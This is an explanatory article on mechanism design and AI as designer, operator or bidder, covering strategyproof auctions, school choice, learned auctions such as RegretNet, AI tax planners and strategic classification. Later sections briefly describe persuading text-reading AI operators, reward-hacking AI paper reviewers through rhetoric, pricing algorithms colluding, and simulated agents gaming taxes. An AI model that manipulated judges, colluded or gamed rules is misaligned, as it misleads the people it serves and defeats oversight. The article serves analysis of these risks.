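# AI systems that design, run or take part in auctions, allocation and voting: incentives, manipulation and oversight

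## How rules can reward honesty, and where an AI enters

Mechanism design is the part of economics that studies how to write rules for a joint decision when the participants know things that the rule-writer does not. A seller does not know what a painting is worth to each bidder, a school district does not know which school each family prefers, and an election authority does not know how voters rank the candidates. All of them have to ask, and people may give a false answer if it serves them better than a true one. The field grew out of Leonid Hurwicz's work on resource allocation around 1960, and *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) dates most of the field's classical results to between 1961 and 1981. According to the same paper, learning AI systems have become both participants in mechanisms and designers of them since 2023.

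A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what people report into an outcome and, where money changes hands, into payments. The designer writes the rules, the operator applies them, and the participants supply the reports. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, treats elections, markets, auctions and government projects as versions of the same problem, since each must combine many private preferences into one decision.

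### An auction in which honesty pays

Suppose a seller has one item, and three bidders value it at 10, 7 and 4. These are private values, meaning that each bidder knows only their own and nothing the others know would change it. The mechanism needs an allocation rule, which determines who gets the item, and a payment rule, which determines who pays what. The winner gains their value minus the price, and the losers gain nothing and pay nothing.

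When the item goes to whoever reports the highest value, the payment rule determines whether bidders have reason to report honestly. If the winner pays nothing, all three bidders will claim huge values, such as a million. If the winner pays their own bid, the first bidder gains nothing by bidding their true value of 10, but would gain 2.99 by winning with a bid of 7.01. To find that bid, they must guess what the second bidder will bid. If they guess 6.50 and bid just above it, they lose the item.

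William Vickrey's solution, the second-price auction, gives the item to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. If everyone bids honestly, the first bidder, who values the item at 10, wins, pays 7 and gains 3. Bidding 8 or 50 would bring the same result, and bidding below 7 would lose the item. The second bidder, who values the item at 7, gains nothing by bidding honestly, but could win only by bidding more than 10, and would then pay 10 and lose 3. The third bidder would lose 6 in the same way. A bid affects only whether its bidder wins, because the highest rival bid sets the winner's price. Bidders want to win when that price is below their value and lose when it is above, and an honest bid achieves this without any knowledge of the rivals.

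A mechanism with this property is called strategyproof, meaning that no participant can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Let U(x | v, r) be the payoff to a participant with true value v who reports x while the others report r. The mechanism is strategyproof if U(v | v, r) ≥ U(x | v, r) for every participant and for all v, x and r. Economists also call such mechanisms truthful or dominant-strategy incentive compatible. Because the inequality is weak, a participant who misreports may end up no worse off, as with the first bidder's bid of 50.

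Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended Vickrey's idea beyond single items. In their family of mechanisms, the operator picks the outcome with the highest total value, and in the usual version each participant pays for the harm their presence does to everyone else. With one item, the first bidder's presence deprives the second of something worth 7, so the first bidder pays 7. With two identical items, the first and second bidders win, and each pays 4, the value the third bidder goes without. The idea also works in reverse for procurement. If three contractors can do a job at costs of 4, 7 and 10, the cheapest wins and receives 7, and none has a reason to inflate the quote.

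### School places, where there are no prices

A school district cannot charge for places, so it has to reward honesty by other means. For example, three pupils, Ada, Ben and Cleo, might apply to three schools, North, South and West, which have one place each. Ada and Ben both want North most, and Ben has the higher priority there. Ada's second choice is South, where she has the highest priority, and her third is West. Cleo wants South most, then West.

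Boston used to fill school places by considering first choices before all others, a procedure economists call the Boston mechanism, or immediate acceptance. In the first round, North takes Ben and South takes Cleo, and both places are final. In the second round, the district considers Ada's second choice, South, but it is already full, so the district sends her to West. Ada had the best claim to the place at South and would have got it if she had falsely ranked South first.

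Deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, starts in the same way but makes every place provisional. North holds Ben and turns Ada away; South holds Cleo. Ada then applies to South. South ranks her above Cleo, so it releases Cleo, who applies to West and gets in. The procedure stops when no school turns anyone away, and the places then become final. Ada risked nothing by trying North first, because schools compare late and early applications on priority alone. The procedure is strategyproof for the pupils, who do the proposing. No comparable procedure can be strategyproof for the schools as well, but that hardly mattered in Boston, because the district set the priorities and the schools had no preferences to report.

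*Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) used the district's own records for 2001–02 to examine how much this matters in practice. Some families clearly ranked schools strategically. The Lyndon, a sought-after elementary school, was the first choice of 151 applicants and the second choice of only 45, since ranking it second would have wasted a choice. When the researchers asked district staff whether every nearby family ranked the Lyndon first, the staff said of course not, because nobody gets in without priority. Other families had not worked this out. Among the kindergarten applicants who got none of their listed schools, the researchers could test 159 cases, and 64% of those applicants would have got a listed school if they had removed the most oversubscribed schools from the top of their list. This calculation changes one family's list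 at a time, and if all of them had made the change, some would have displaced others.

The district itself had been giving similar advice. Its guide for parents, quoted in *The Boston Public School Match* by Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, suggested that they "consider choosing less popular schools" to improve their odds of getting their first choice. Roughly 80% of applicants got their stated first choice, but some may have listed a school they expected to get rather than the one they wanted most. The School Committee voted unanimously for deferred acceptance in July 2005. Other districts have followed. Chalkbeat's *Students will get more power in Philadelphia's revamped school admissions process* (2024) reports that Philadelphia adopted a version of it for its selective schools.

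It is less clear whether honest play also produces fairer results. The case for deferred acceptance in Boston rested partly on fairness to families who strategised badly. England banned immediate acceptance nationally, and 16 local authorities had to switch to deferred acceptance, which another 49 already used. Terrier, Pathak and Ren (2026), in *From Immediate Acceptance to Deferred Acceptance*, found that the change lowered the measured quality of school for poorer pupils more than for richer ones, mainly because fewer poorer pupils got into selective schools. This is evidence against treating strategyproofness as a stand-in for equity. Strategyproofness concerns incentives, and a district that wants a particular distribution of places also has to look at its admission priorities.

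### Voting, and rules that play on a participant's behalf

Rewarding honesty is harder in elections. A majority vote between two candidates is strategyproof, but with three candidates a voter can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly. Suppose that four voters choose B, four choose C, and a tie goes to C. A ninth voter prefers A to B and B to C. If this voter honestly votes for A, C wins the tie. Voting for B instead would elect B, whom the voter prefers to C.

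Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that redesigning the ballot cannot solve this problem in general. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that always name a single winner, have at least three possible winners, and let voters rank them in any order. The only strategyproof rule of this kind is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins. Every other such rule gives some voter, in some situation, a reason to misreport. The theorem assumes that voters might hold any ranking of the outcomes, which is realistic in politics but not in an auction. Auctions can avoid this result because bidders all prefer paying less to paying more, and the operator can use the payments to align their interests. Deferred acceptance avoids it because each pupil cares only about their own place, not where everyone else goes.

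By contrast, the revelation principle, from the same decade, makes the search for honest rules much easier. Suppose a mechanism achieves a result because each participant has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Then some mechanism achieves the same result, with the same payments, by just asking people for their private information, and honesty is their best answer. The proof constructs this mechanism by having it take each person's report and play their old best strategy for them. For example, suppose an auctioneer raises the price until one bidder is left, and three bidders value the item at 10, 7 and 4. The sensible strategy is to stay in until the price reaches one's value, so the bidding stops at 7. A program that collects the three values and runs this auction internally also awards the item to the bidder with the value of 10 at a price of 7, which makes it a second-price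 auction.

Software that takes a person's wishes and then plays for them is an old idea in this theory. Nisan notes that longer procedures can still be useful despite the principle, since several rounds can spare people from working out and communicating everything at once. The proof also assumes that the software plays the right strategy for the right person, and whether AI agents do so is an open question.

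### What the guarantees take for granted

These theorems hold only under certain conditions. Textbooks pass quickly over several of these conditions because they are so natural in a saleroom full of people. Nisan's standard model, for instance, includes the assumption that everyone knows the rules of the game. The table lists six of the conditions and what can go wrong in the three-bidder auction when each one fails.

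| Assumption | What can happen to values 10, 7 and 4 without it |
|---|---|
| The rule is fixed and known | The seller learns from today's bid of 10 and sets a minimum price of 9 in tomorrow's sale, so the first bidder's honesty costs 2 |
| The operator follows the rule | The seller claims that the second-highest bid was 9, and the first bidder cannot check |
| A report carries information and cannot alter the rule | The second bidder attaches a message to the bid, and the message persuades the operator to ignore the bid of 10 |
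| Each participant knows and pursues their own interest | The second bidder mistakes a value of 7 for 12, wins, pays 10 and loses 3 |
| Identities are real | The seller bids 9 under an invented name, and the price rises from 7 to 9 |
| Participants act separately | The first bidder pays the second to stay away, and the price falls to 4 |

All of these failures can happen without AI. Dishonest auctioneers and bidding rings long predate it, and a strategyproof rule does not by itself protect against participants who coordinate. An AI system changes how easily some of the assumptions fail and how hard the failures are to notice. The effect depends on whether the system designs the rules, runs the process or takes part in it.

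### An AI as designer, operator or participant

As a designer, an AI system produces the rule itself. *Deterministic-Allocation and Anonymous Joint Advertising in E-commerce Platforms* (2025) describes JTransNet, a neural network that decides which advertisers get places on a real shopping platform and what they pay. In a month-long test on 40% of the traffic, it raised revenue by 1.87% over the platform's previous auction, and the platform then deployed it fully. Its developers accept a rule that is only nearly incentive compatible because it can earn more than an exactly incentive-compatible one. Vickrey could prove that bidders gain nothing by misreporting in a second-price auction, but for this network the possible gain, called incentive regret, has to be estimated.

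When a trained network runs the auction, the assumption most at risk is that the rule is fixed and known. The second-price rule can be stated in a sentence, but a network's rule consists of a great many numerical weights, which bidders cannot inspect and the platform may change by retraining. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026) extracts internal features from a trained auction network and tests whether they separate the three possible outcomes of a two-bidder sale (no sale, or a win for either bidder). Its benchmark is Roger Myerson's auction, which has been proved to earn the most revenue in that setting. This method is useful to an auditor with full access to the model, which bidders do not have. It also depends on having a known best rule for comparison, and many of the auctions that platforms run have none.

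*The AI Rules Are Being Rewritten By The Players Themselves*, an August 2026 United Nations University commentary by Tshilidzi Marwala, raises the related worry that a learning system may do well in testing and then adopt unforeseen strategies once in use. Marwala offers no experiment, but the logical point holds without one, since a proof about one set of weights does not carry over to the next.

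An AI is the operator when it applies the rule to the reports. JTransNet also does this, running on the platform's auction server and computing each result in under ten milliseconds on average. Ordinary programs, such as those that run deferred acceptance, already do this job, but their procedure is public and anyone with the data can rerun it. Even so, when Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues reran Boston's published procedure on the district's records, they could not reproduce 8.3% of kindergarten assignments, which they traced to causes such as places assigned by hand and unwritten policies. When the operator is a learned model, an outsider who finds a discrepancy has a harder time telling whether the rule was broken or the result is what the rule produces.

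When an AI is the operator, a participant's report may also do more than carry information. A program that compares numerical bids cannot be persuaded by them, but a system that reads text may be influenced by its wording. *LLM-Auction* (2025) compares designs for placing advertisements in chatbot answers. One of them, *RAG-Auction*, chooses advertisements before the language model writes its answer, based on their relevance as measured by a retrieval system, so an advertiser's wording can matter as well as its bid. If a language model makes the decision outright, as when it scores tenders for a contract, it receives both the participant's report and the operator's instructions as text.

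AI is already used most widely as a participant, through auto-bidders, which are programs that place bids for a user who states only a goal, a value or a budget. Google and other large advertising platforms offer them. The advertiser names a target, such as five pounds of sales for every pound spent, and the program sets a bid for each slot as it comes up. This puts in doubt the assumption that each participant knows and pursues their own interest, because the user has the interest but the program places the bids.

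Which payment rule rewards honesty depends on what the bidder wants. Vickrey's proof that honest bidding is best in a second-price auction covers only bidders who want the largest difference between value and price. Suppose an advertiser instead tells its program to win as much total value as possible without spending more than that total. In one second-price auction, a slot is worth 10 to the advertiser and the rival bids 7, so the program wins with 3 to spare. In another, the slot is worth 7 and the rival bids 10. An honest bid would lose, but a bid of 11 wins at a price of 10. The program has then spent 17 to win 17 of value, so overbidding was the right choice given its instruction. *LLM-Auction* shows that a different payment rule can reward honesty for bidders of this kind. Advertisers who maximise value under a return target do best by reporting truthfully when the winner pays their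 own bid, provided that a higher bid never wins less. In a single auction, this is because a lower bid saves money that such an advertiser does not count, and a higher one breaks the target.

More general agents have similar problems. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that nobody can write down a person's preferences in full, so an agent that shops or negotiates for someone will sometimes choose what that person would not have chosen. They warn that third parties might manipulate those choices, and that even an agent built to optimise may be optimising something other than its user's goal. Such an agent is like the second bidder who mistook 7 for 12, whose user lost 3 even though the mechanism was strategyproof.

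Agents also make the last two assumptions in the table less likely to hold. One person can launch many agents under different names at little cost. Agents can also stop competing without an agreement. Hadfield and Koh cite laboratory studies and one study of a real market in which separate pricing algorithms arrived at prices above the level that competition would produce.

The same firm can also run the auction and represent a bidder in it, as when a platform sells advertising slots and supplies the auto-bidder. In Vickrey's auction, the first bidder could safely reveal a value of 10 because the rule capped the price at 7, but here the bidder gives that value to the company that collects the payment.

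## Rules designed by machine learning and the meaning of almost truthful

Myerson's auction earns a seller more than any other strategyproof rule when there is one item for sale. Sellers often have several items, and much less is known about the best rule for that case. Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017) note in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* that decades of research had not fully settled even the case of two bidders and two items. In 2002, the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm had proposed having a computer search for the rule, an approach they named automated mechanism design.

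### Honesty as a constraint

The search is an optimisation problem. The designer needs an allocation rule and a payment rule, which together fix the outcome for every possible set of reports. Among all such pairs, the computer looks for the one with the highest expected revenue, or the highest total welfare if that is the designer's aim. Novikov states the problem with two constraints. Honesty must be each participant's best report, and an honest participant must never do worse than by staying away, which economists call individual rationality. In the earlier notation, where U(x | v, r) is the payoff from reporting x, the problem is:

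maximise the average total payment, subject to U(v | v, r) ≥ U(x | v, r) and U(v | v, r) ≥ 0 for every participant and all v, x and r.

Suppose a seller has one item and one buyer, who is equally likely to value it at 4 or 10. The seller would like to charge whatever value the buyer reports, for an average of 7. But a buyer with a value of 10 would then report 4 and save 6, so the honesty constraint rules this out. Selling at 4 regardless of the report satisfies the constraint and earns 4. The best option is to refuse to sell to a buyer who reports 4, which lets the seller charge 10 to a buyer who reports 10 and earns 5 on average. The computer also searches the options in between, such as giving a buyer who reports 4 the item half the time for a payment of 2. A buyer with a value of 10 could then get a payoff of 3 by lying, so the seller can charge them only 7, and the average is 4.5.

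When values come from a short list, all of this can be written as a linear program, which standard software solves exactly, but the program can be very large. Dütting and colleagues tried it with two bidders and three items, rounding each value to one of five levels. That gives 15,625 possible sets of bids, and the program must choose six chances of winning and two payments for each, or about 100,000 unknowns. Each bidder could also replace any report with 124 others, which adds almost four million honesty constraints. The program took 69 hours to solve. Its rule also worked badly on actual values that fell between the five levels, sometimes charging honest bidders more than their items were worth to them.

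### How RegretNet learns an auction

Dütting and colleagues replaced the list of unknowns with neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable weights. Their system, RegretNet, has an allocation network and a payment network, and both take all the bids as input. The allocation network produces each bidder's chance of winning each item. Its last step turns the scores for each item into shares that add up to one, including a share for not selling, so the auction never allocates an item twice. The payment network sets what fraction, between 0 and 1, of the reported value of what they receive each bidder pays, so an honest bidder never pays more than their value.

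Nothing in this structure makes honesty the best choice, so the training has to encourage it. The measure is incentive regret, the most a participant could gain by misreporting. When the winner pays their own bid, the bidder with a value of 10 has an incentive regret of 3 against bids of 7 and 4, since a bid just over 7 gains almost that much. The other two bidders have none, because they could win only by paying more than the item is worth to them. RegretNet uses the average of this quantity over the values that bidders are likely to have:

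Rᵢ = average over v and r of [ maxₓ U(x | v, r) − U(v | v, r) ]

Reporting x = v is always possible, so the term in brackets is never negative. If the average is exactly zero, misreporting brings no gain except in cases that have zero probability.

Each round of training begins with 128 sets of values drawn from the distribution that the designer assumes. For every bidder in every set, the program holds the other bids fixed, starts from some false bid and moves it in 25 small steps in whatever direction raises that bidder's payoff. The result is an estimate of the best lie. The program then adjusts the network weights to reduce a single number, the training loss:

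loss = −(average revenue) + Σ λᵢRᵢ + (ρ/2)(Σ Rᵢ)²

Higher revenue lowers the loss, and higher regret raises it. Every 100 rounds the program increases each λᵢ in proportion to the remaining regret, so the penalty grows until bidders gain little by lying. According to *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022), the initial λ, ρ and the rate at which ρ changes control the trade-off between revenue and regret. The designer therefore partly decides how close to truthful the auction becomes.

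Dütting and colleagues trained on 640,000 sets of values and tested on 10,000 new ones, this time with 2,000 search steps from each of 1,000 starting points. For one bidder and two items, with each value equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the theoretical maximum revenue for a strategyproof auction is 0.550. RegretNet earned 0.554, with average regret below 0.001, and could exceed that maximum only because it is not quite strategyproof. With two bidders and two items it earned 0.878, again with regret below 0.001, while the best strategyproof auction from an earlier computer search earned 0.862. RegretNet took about nine hours on the problem that took the linear program 69, and its average regret was below 0.001, compared with 0.019 for the linear program. It also handled five bidders and ten items in under 13 hours.

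### Why a small average is not a guarantee

Suppose one set of values in a thousand lets a bidder gain 1 by lying, and the rest allow no gain. Average regret is then 0.001, about the level that RegretNet reports. In an auction of two items worth at most 1 each, a gain of 1 is half the largest possible payoff, and a bidder who can recognise when lying brings that gain will lie. If such sets of values are rarer, testing may miss them completely. If they make up one set in 100,000, a test on 10,000 sets will include none of them about nine times in ten.

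Dütting and colleagues prove that, with enough training data, average regret on that data is close to average regret on new values. The result protects against a network that happens to suit its training sample, but it covers only average regret. It also assumes that the program has found each bidder's best lie, which a search in small steps may miss.

Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, measured how much such a search misses. They built networks from units that output either zero or their input, and wrote each unit into an integer program, a problem in which some unknowns can only be 0 or 1. For a given set of values, a solver can then find a bidder's best possible lie and prove that none is better. On average, the step-by-step search had found only about 60–80% of the true regret. In one auction with two bidders and two items, the search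 found an average regret of 0.009 per bidder, while the solver found 0.014. The best lie was often far from the honest bid, which helps to explain why a search that moves in small steps can miss it. A few sets of values allowed gains of about 0.1, many times the average.

There are good reasons to tolerate small incentive regret in a one-off sale among strangers. Incentive regret is calculated as if the bidder knew everyone else's bids, but bidders in a sealed auction don't. A lie that is profitable against one set of rival bids may lose money against another, and working out which lies are profitable may cost more than it earns. These reasons are weaker on an advertising platform, where the same firms may meet in thousands of auctions a day and software can test different bids cheaply. Curry and colleagues add the fairness argument from Boston's school reform, since the gains from an almost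 truthful rule go to the participants who are best at looking for them.

The choice between averages and worst cases is also much older than neural networks. Novikov describes a Russian tradition, the theory of active systems, which Vladimir Burkov began in 1969. It typically assumes only a range of possibilities for what participants privately know, without probabilities, and judges a rule by its worst result over that range.

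### Proving the limit, or building honesty in

Curry and colleagues' method replaces an estimate with a proof, but each proof covers only one bidder at one set of values. Curry and colleagues checked 1,000 sets for each of the smaller auctions and 250 for each of the larger ones. The average time per check ranged from a few hundredths of a second to 26 seconds with two items, and was more than two and a half minutes with two bidders and three items. They also had to change the network so the solver could represent it. One version avoids products of unknowns, which makes it easier to solve, but in about 5% of cases honest bidders paid slightly more than their value.

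*Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) reports the stronger result that integer programming verified all of the paper's RegretNet auctions as fully strategyproof. Verification times ranged from 21 to 100 minutes for one group of ten auctions. The paper used RegretNet mainly for comparison, and suggests that three or more bidders may need far more training. A platform that retrains its network every week would have to repeat the verification each time.

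The alternative is to search only among rules that are strategyproof whatever numbers the training produces. *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) does this with a generalised version of the Clarke and Groves mechanisms. An affine maximiser auction gives every bidder a weight and every possible outcome a bonus, picks the outcome with the highest weighted total, and charges bidders for the effect of their presence on everyone else. If three bidders value an item at 10, 7 and 4, with equal weights and a bonus of 8 for the seller keeping it, the first bidder wins because 10 beats 8. That bidder pays 8, because the seller would otherwise have kept the item, so the bonus acts as a minimum price. Training adjusts the weights, the bonuses and the list of outcomes, and honest bidding stays optimal. However, the restriction excludes some rules that would raise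 more revenue.

Menus avoid that restriction. In a second-price auction, the bidder with a value of 10 in effect chooses between buying the item for 7 and not buying it. Their bid doesn't change these options. The operator uses it only to pick the option they prefer, so lying can only lead to a worse pick for them. Peter Hammond proved in 1979 that every strategyproof auction gives each bidder a menu that depends only on the other bids. RochetNet, which Dütting and colleagues introduced alongside RegretNet, learns such a menu directly, but only for a single bidder.

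When several bidders choose from separate menus, two may pick the same item. Giving each of them a smaller share would not solve the problem, because one bidder's share would then depend on the other's choice, which depends in turn on the first bidder's own report. In *GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024), neural networks learn a menu for each bidder from the other bids, with a penalty whenever choices clash. After training, an integer program raises some prices until no clash remains on a grid of possible values. The program leaves a safety margin at each grid point, which also covers the values in between because the menus can change only so quickly as bids change. The resulting auction is exactly strategyproof.

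Wang and colleagues compared the revenue of these designs when each value was drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The RegretNet row gives the better of the results for RegretNet and a later variant.

| Rule | Two bidders, two items | Three bidders, five items | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction for each item | 0.667 | 2.500 | Exact |
| Myerson's auction for each item | 0.833 | 2.657 | Exact |
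| AMenuNet, an affine maximiser | 0.863 | 2.801 | Exact |
| GemNet | 0.878 | 3.124 | Exact |
| RegretNet | 0.908 | 2.651 | Approximate, with estimated regret of 0.0005 and 0.011 |

In the smaller auction, exact truthfulness lowers revenue by about 3%, or by less using the figure for GemNet in the paper's main text, which is 0.8979 instead of 0.878. In the larger one, RegretNet has the highest regret of any auction in the comparison, yet it earns less than selling each item separately with Myerson's rule. Approximate truthfulness does not always raise revenue, because a bigger network is harder to train well.

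GemNet is slow to compute and limited in scope. For two bidders and two items, the price adjustment at first required 10,000 integer programs, which took an average of 2.7 hours each. Several shortcuts reduced this to about 3,500 programs of roughly a second each, but the number still grows exponentially with bidders and items. The method also assumes either that a bidder's value for a bundle is the sum of the values of its items or that the bidder wants only one item, so it does not cover a bidder for whom two licences are worth more together than apart. Like the others, its proof covers only incentives. If the designer has assumed the wrong distribution of values, bidders will still be honest, but revenue may be poor.

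### Taxes learned from simulated workers

Machine learning can also design rules for a whole economy, where lying is much harder to define. A government that taxes income does not know how productive each person could be, and people can respond to the tax by working less, shifting income between years or trading differently. No short formula gives the best response to all of this.

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) uses a simulated economy to design income taxes. Four or ten agents move around a small grid world, collecting wood and stone, trading them and building houses. Some are more skilled builders than others, but the planner that sets the tax rates cannot observe their skill. It sets a rate for each income bracket at the start of each of ten tax years, and the revenue is shared equally among the agents. Both the agents and the planner learn by reinforcement learning,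 trying actions and repeating the ones that bring more reward. An agent's reward is its income after tax, less the burden of work, and the planner's is a measure of social welfare. The agents first practise under highly random taxes, so that they already respond sensibly to a wide range of rates when the planner starts to optimise.

Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which derives tax rates from the income distribution and the elasticity of income, or how strongly incomes respond to tax rates. In a simple economy where each agent makes a single decision, the planner arrived at almost the same taxes as the formula. In the grid world with four agents, the planner achieved 8% higher welfare than the formula on one measure and 12% higher on another, which multiplies equality by productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. Zheng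 and colleagues attribute the difference to interactions that the formula leaves out. For example, a high tax on the most skilled builder made that agent buy less wood and stone, which lowered the incomes of agents far from that tax bracket.

The agents also learned to game the tax. The learned schedule taxed middle incomes at the highest rates, so high earners bunched their income into some years and earned little in others to get more of it into lightly taxed brackets. They did not do this under a stylised version of the US federal schedule, whose rates rise steadily with income. Welfare was still higher under the learned schedule, so the planner did not need to remove every opportunity for gaming to do well.

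Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated from past data break down when policy changes, because people change their behaviour in response. Zheng and colleagues claim that their method escapes this critique, since the agents adapt to every new tax schedule during training. This partly answers the objection. A fixed elasticity would have been badly wrong in their simulation, where ordinary estimation gave a figure of about 0.87 and the Saez formula worked best with about 3. But the agents can adapt only through the actions that the programmers gave them. They can shift income between years, but they cannot hide it, move abroad or hire an accountant, so a tax tuned on them has not been tested on anyone who can. The developers accept this limit and write that their results are "not ready to be implemented as real-world policy". A follow-up paper, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven,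 Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), calls the work a proof of concept and does not endorse its learned policies for actual use.

### When a language model writes the schedule

One response is to make the simulated people more like real ones. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, for both the workers and the planner. Each of the 100 workers has a written biography, with skills drawn from US census data, and chooses how many hours to work. The planner reads a summary of incomes, welfare and its own best past results, then changes each tax bracket by up to 20 points. The workers have 128 steps to settle before the next change. The model's weights stay fixed, so all of the learning happens in the text it reads.

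With seven tax brackets, the planner's schedule raised simulated welfare by 93% over the US federal rates, while a schedule based on Saez's approach raised it by 114%. The Saez schedule also did better with three brackets. The main comparison therefore does not support the abstract's description of the results as an improvement on Saez. However, the researchers built the Saez schedules by searching near the planner's solution, an advantage that Saez's approach would not normally have.

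The large gain over the federal rates also depends on how the simulation defines welfare. In the seven-bracket version, the language model judges whether each worker is satisfied with their taxes, and a schedule that is off by a single bracket halves a worker's utility. Some of the 93% gain may therefore come from matching a language model's idea of what a teacher or an entrepreneur thinks about tax. The planner's results also depend on the wording of its instructions. It reached 84.9% of the best welfare the researchers found with its full instructions, but only 63.0% without the sentence that told it to stick with what had worked.

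Karten and colleagues offer no proof that the language model's rule makes honest behaviour optimal, and they test it only narrowly. In the simulation, income is skill multiplied by hours, so no worker can under-report it. The experiments show how 100 copies of one model change their working hours in response to a tax, but not what a person or a more capable model would do to avoid it. For an auction, Curry and colleagues' solver could calculate how much a bidder would gain from the best lie at a given set of values. No one has an equivalent calculation for a tax schedule that emerges from a conversation between language models.

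The other response is to try the rule on people. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster and colleagues at DeepMind used reinforcement learning to design a rule for sharing out jointly earned money, aiming to win a majority vote. People then played for real money under two rules, one designed by the AI system and one by humans, and voted for one of them. The learned rule reduced the initial differences in wealth and penalised free riders, who benefit from the common pot without contributing their share. It won the vote and was also more popular than rules written by human players and several standard alternatives.

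This is better evidence than any simulation because real people could reject the rule. But it comes from a laboratory game, and players who lived under the rule for years would have more time to find its weak points. Some players can still gain by holding back their contributions under a rule that wins a majority, so popularity doesn't make a rule strategyproof. The majority may also favour a rule because it gives them a larger share of other players' money. In one of Karten and colleagues' simulations, three workers elected a planner each year. Two of them kept voting for each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off.

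## Influencing a model that makes the decision

Almost every rule described so far acts on numbers or rankings, such as bids, incomes and lists of schools. A learned model can also judge whole documents. It can rank job applicants, score papers for a conference or compare tenders for a public contract, as Albania's government has announced an AI system will do. A shopper can also let a language model choose among sellers. In each case, the people who want a favourable decision write much of what the model reads, so they have a strong incentive to find out what leads to one.

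### Free text has no single honest report

Testing for strategyproofness means comparing an honest report with every other report. In an auction, a bidder who values a painting at 10 has exactly one honest bid, but a nurse applying for a job could write thousands of honest letters. If she writes two accurate letters and the model scores them 64 and 71, she can gain 7 points by sending the second, without lying. It is then unclear which letter should count as the honest report v in the inequality U(v | v, r) ≥ U(x | v, r).

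One solution is to count every accurate account of the same facts as honest. The rule would then have to give all accurate accounts the same score and give no inaccurate account a higher one. The nurse's letters break the first condition by 7 points, a gap that corresponds to incentive regret in an auction. Curry and colleagues' solver could find the largest gap for bids, but nobody can do so for letters, because the possible letters are practically endless. A test can only show that the largest gap is at least as big as the one produced by the best rewording tried.

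*Style over Substance?* (2026) tests how writing style affects AI reviews of scientific papers. The researchers rewrote each paper in different styles without changing the research, and a language model reviewed one version at a time and scored it overall from 1 to 10. The effects of style had the same direction and significance when the researchers changed the reviewer's instructions, so better instructions may not remove them. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) cites work in which an attacker learns which edits raise a particular judge's scores without changing the text's meaning. It also cites evidence that judges may favour text from their own model family. If they do, an applicant could gain by drafting with the model the institution uses as its judge.

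Requiring equal scores for all accurate accounts is sometimes too strict, because a clearly written paper is more useful and a reviewer may reasonably give credit for that. Someone therefore has to decide which differences in wording should count before anyone can judge whether the rule rewards honesty.

### Raising the pass mark

The problem is easier to analyse when the applicant's features are a few numbers. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that pupils from homes with many books tend to do better at school. A school could use the number of books to choose its pupils, but books are cheap, and parents could buy many that nobody reads.

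Strategic classification is the problem of deciding about people who change their features in response to the decision rule. Hardt and colleagues treat it as a game in which the decider first publishes a rule f that labels every possible applicant +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). An applicant with features x sees the rule and may change them to y at a cost c(x, y), for a payoff of f(y) − c(x, y). Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so an applicant who would otherwise be rejected makes the lowest-cost change that leads to acceptance if it costs less than 2. The decider's payoff is the share of applicants whose label is correct for their original features.

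Suppose an institution wants to accept everyone whose true score is at least 60, and applicants will pay to raise their scores by up to 10 points. If the institution sets the pass mark at 60, an applicant with a true score of 50 will pay for 10 points and pass. If it sets the mark at 70, an applicant at 60 will pay to reach it but one at 59 won't, so the institution accepts exactly the people it wanted. However, everyone with a true score from 60 up to 70 now has to pay to be accepted.

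If there is one applicant at each whole score, a pass mark of 60 leads the ten applicants scoring 50 to 59 to buy 55 points in total (10 + 9 + … + 1). A pass mark of 70 leads the ten scoring 60 to 69 to buy the same number. Raising the mark leaves total spending unchanged but shifts it from people who should be rejected to people who should be accepted. The decider's payoff is unaffected by this shift because it counts only correct labels.

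The higher mark also works only if everyone can afford the same increase. If some applicants can pay for 20 points and others for none, a mark of 70 admits a rich applicant with a true score of 50 and rejects a poor one with 65. Hardt and colleagues assume that the decider knows how much each change in features costs. They prove that an efficient method can find a nearly optimal rule when that cost is the difference between a price for the new features and a price for the old ones, as with extra books. For general costs, even getting close to the best achievable accuracy is NP-hard, so computer scientists do not expect any efficient method to exist.

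Hardt and colleagues also tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Disguising spam can defeat its purpose, as when a spammer has to remove a link to harmful software. Their rule classified reviews more accurately than a standard method, even when there was little gaming and the assumptions about how hard it is to disguise a review were far off.

Institutions often respond to gaming by keeping the decision rule secret, as with credit scores. Hardt and colleagues object that information leaks, that outsiders can learn about a rule from its decisions, and that regulation sometimes requires openness. They accept that good accuracy may require secrecy in some cases.

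An institution can also adjust its rule after each intake instead of committing to one. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) shows that this can let the applicants become the leader in the game. In the example, the applicants would choose their scores by anticipating how the institution will reset the mark, just as the institution previously set the mark by anticipating how they would respond. Frequent retraining may therefore give applicants more influence over the rule, although it looks like a way to keep up with them.

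Some changes in features are real improvements. An applicant with a score of 50 might hire a tutor, learn the material and reach 60, and should then be accepted. Another might reach 60 by memorising past answers. The model of Hardt and colleagues treats accepting either applicant as an error because it judges them by their original features. If all the extra points came from learning, a pass mark of 60 would be better than 70, because people in the fifties would study and become qualified. They could not reach 70, so that mark would give them no reason to study. Deciders who want to encourage improvement therefore need features that are hard to raise without it, such as the result of a supervised exam on new questions.

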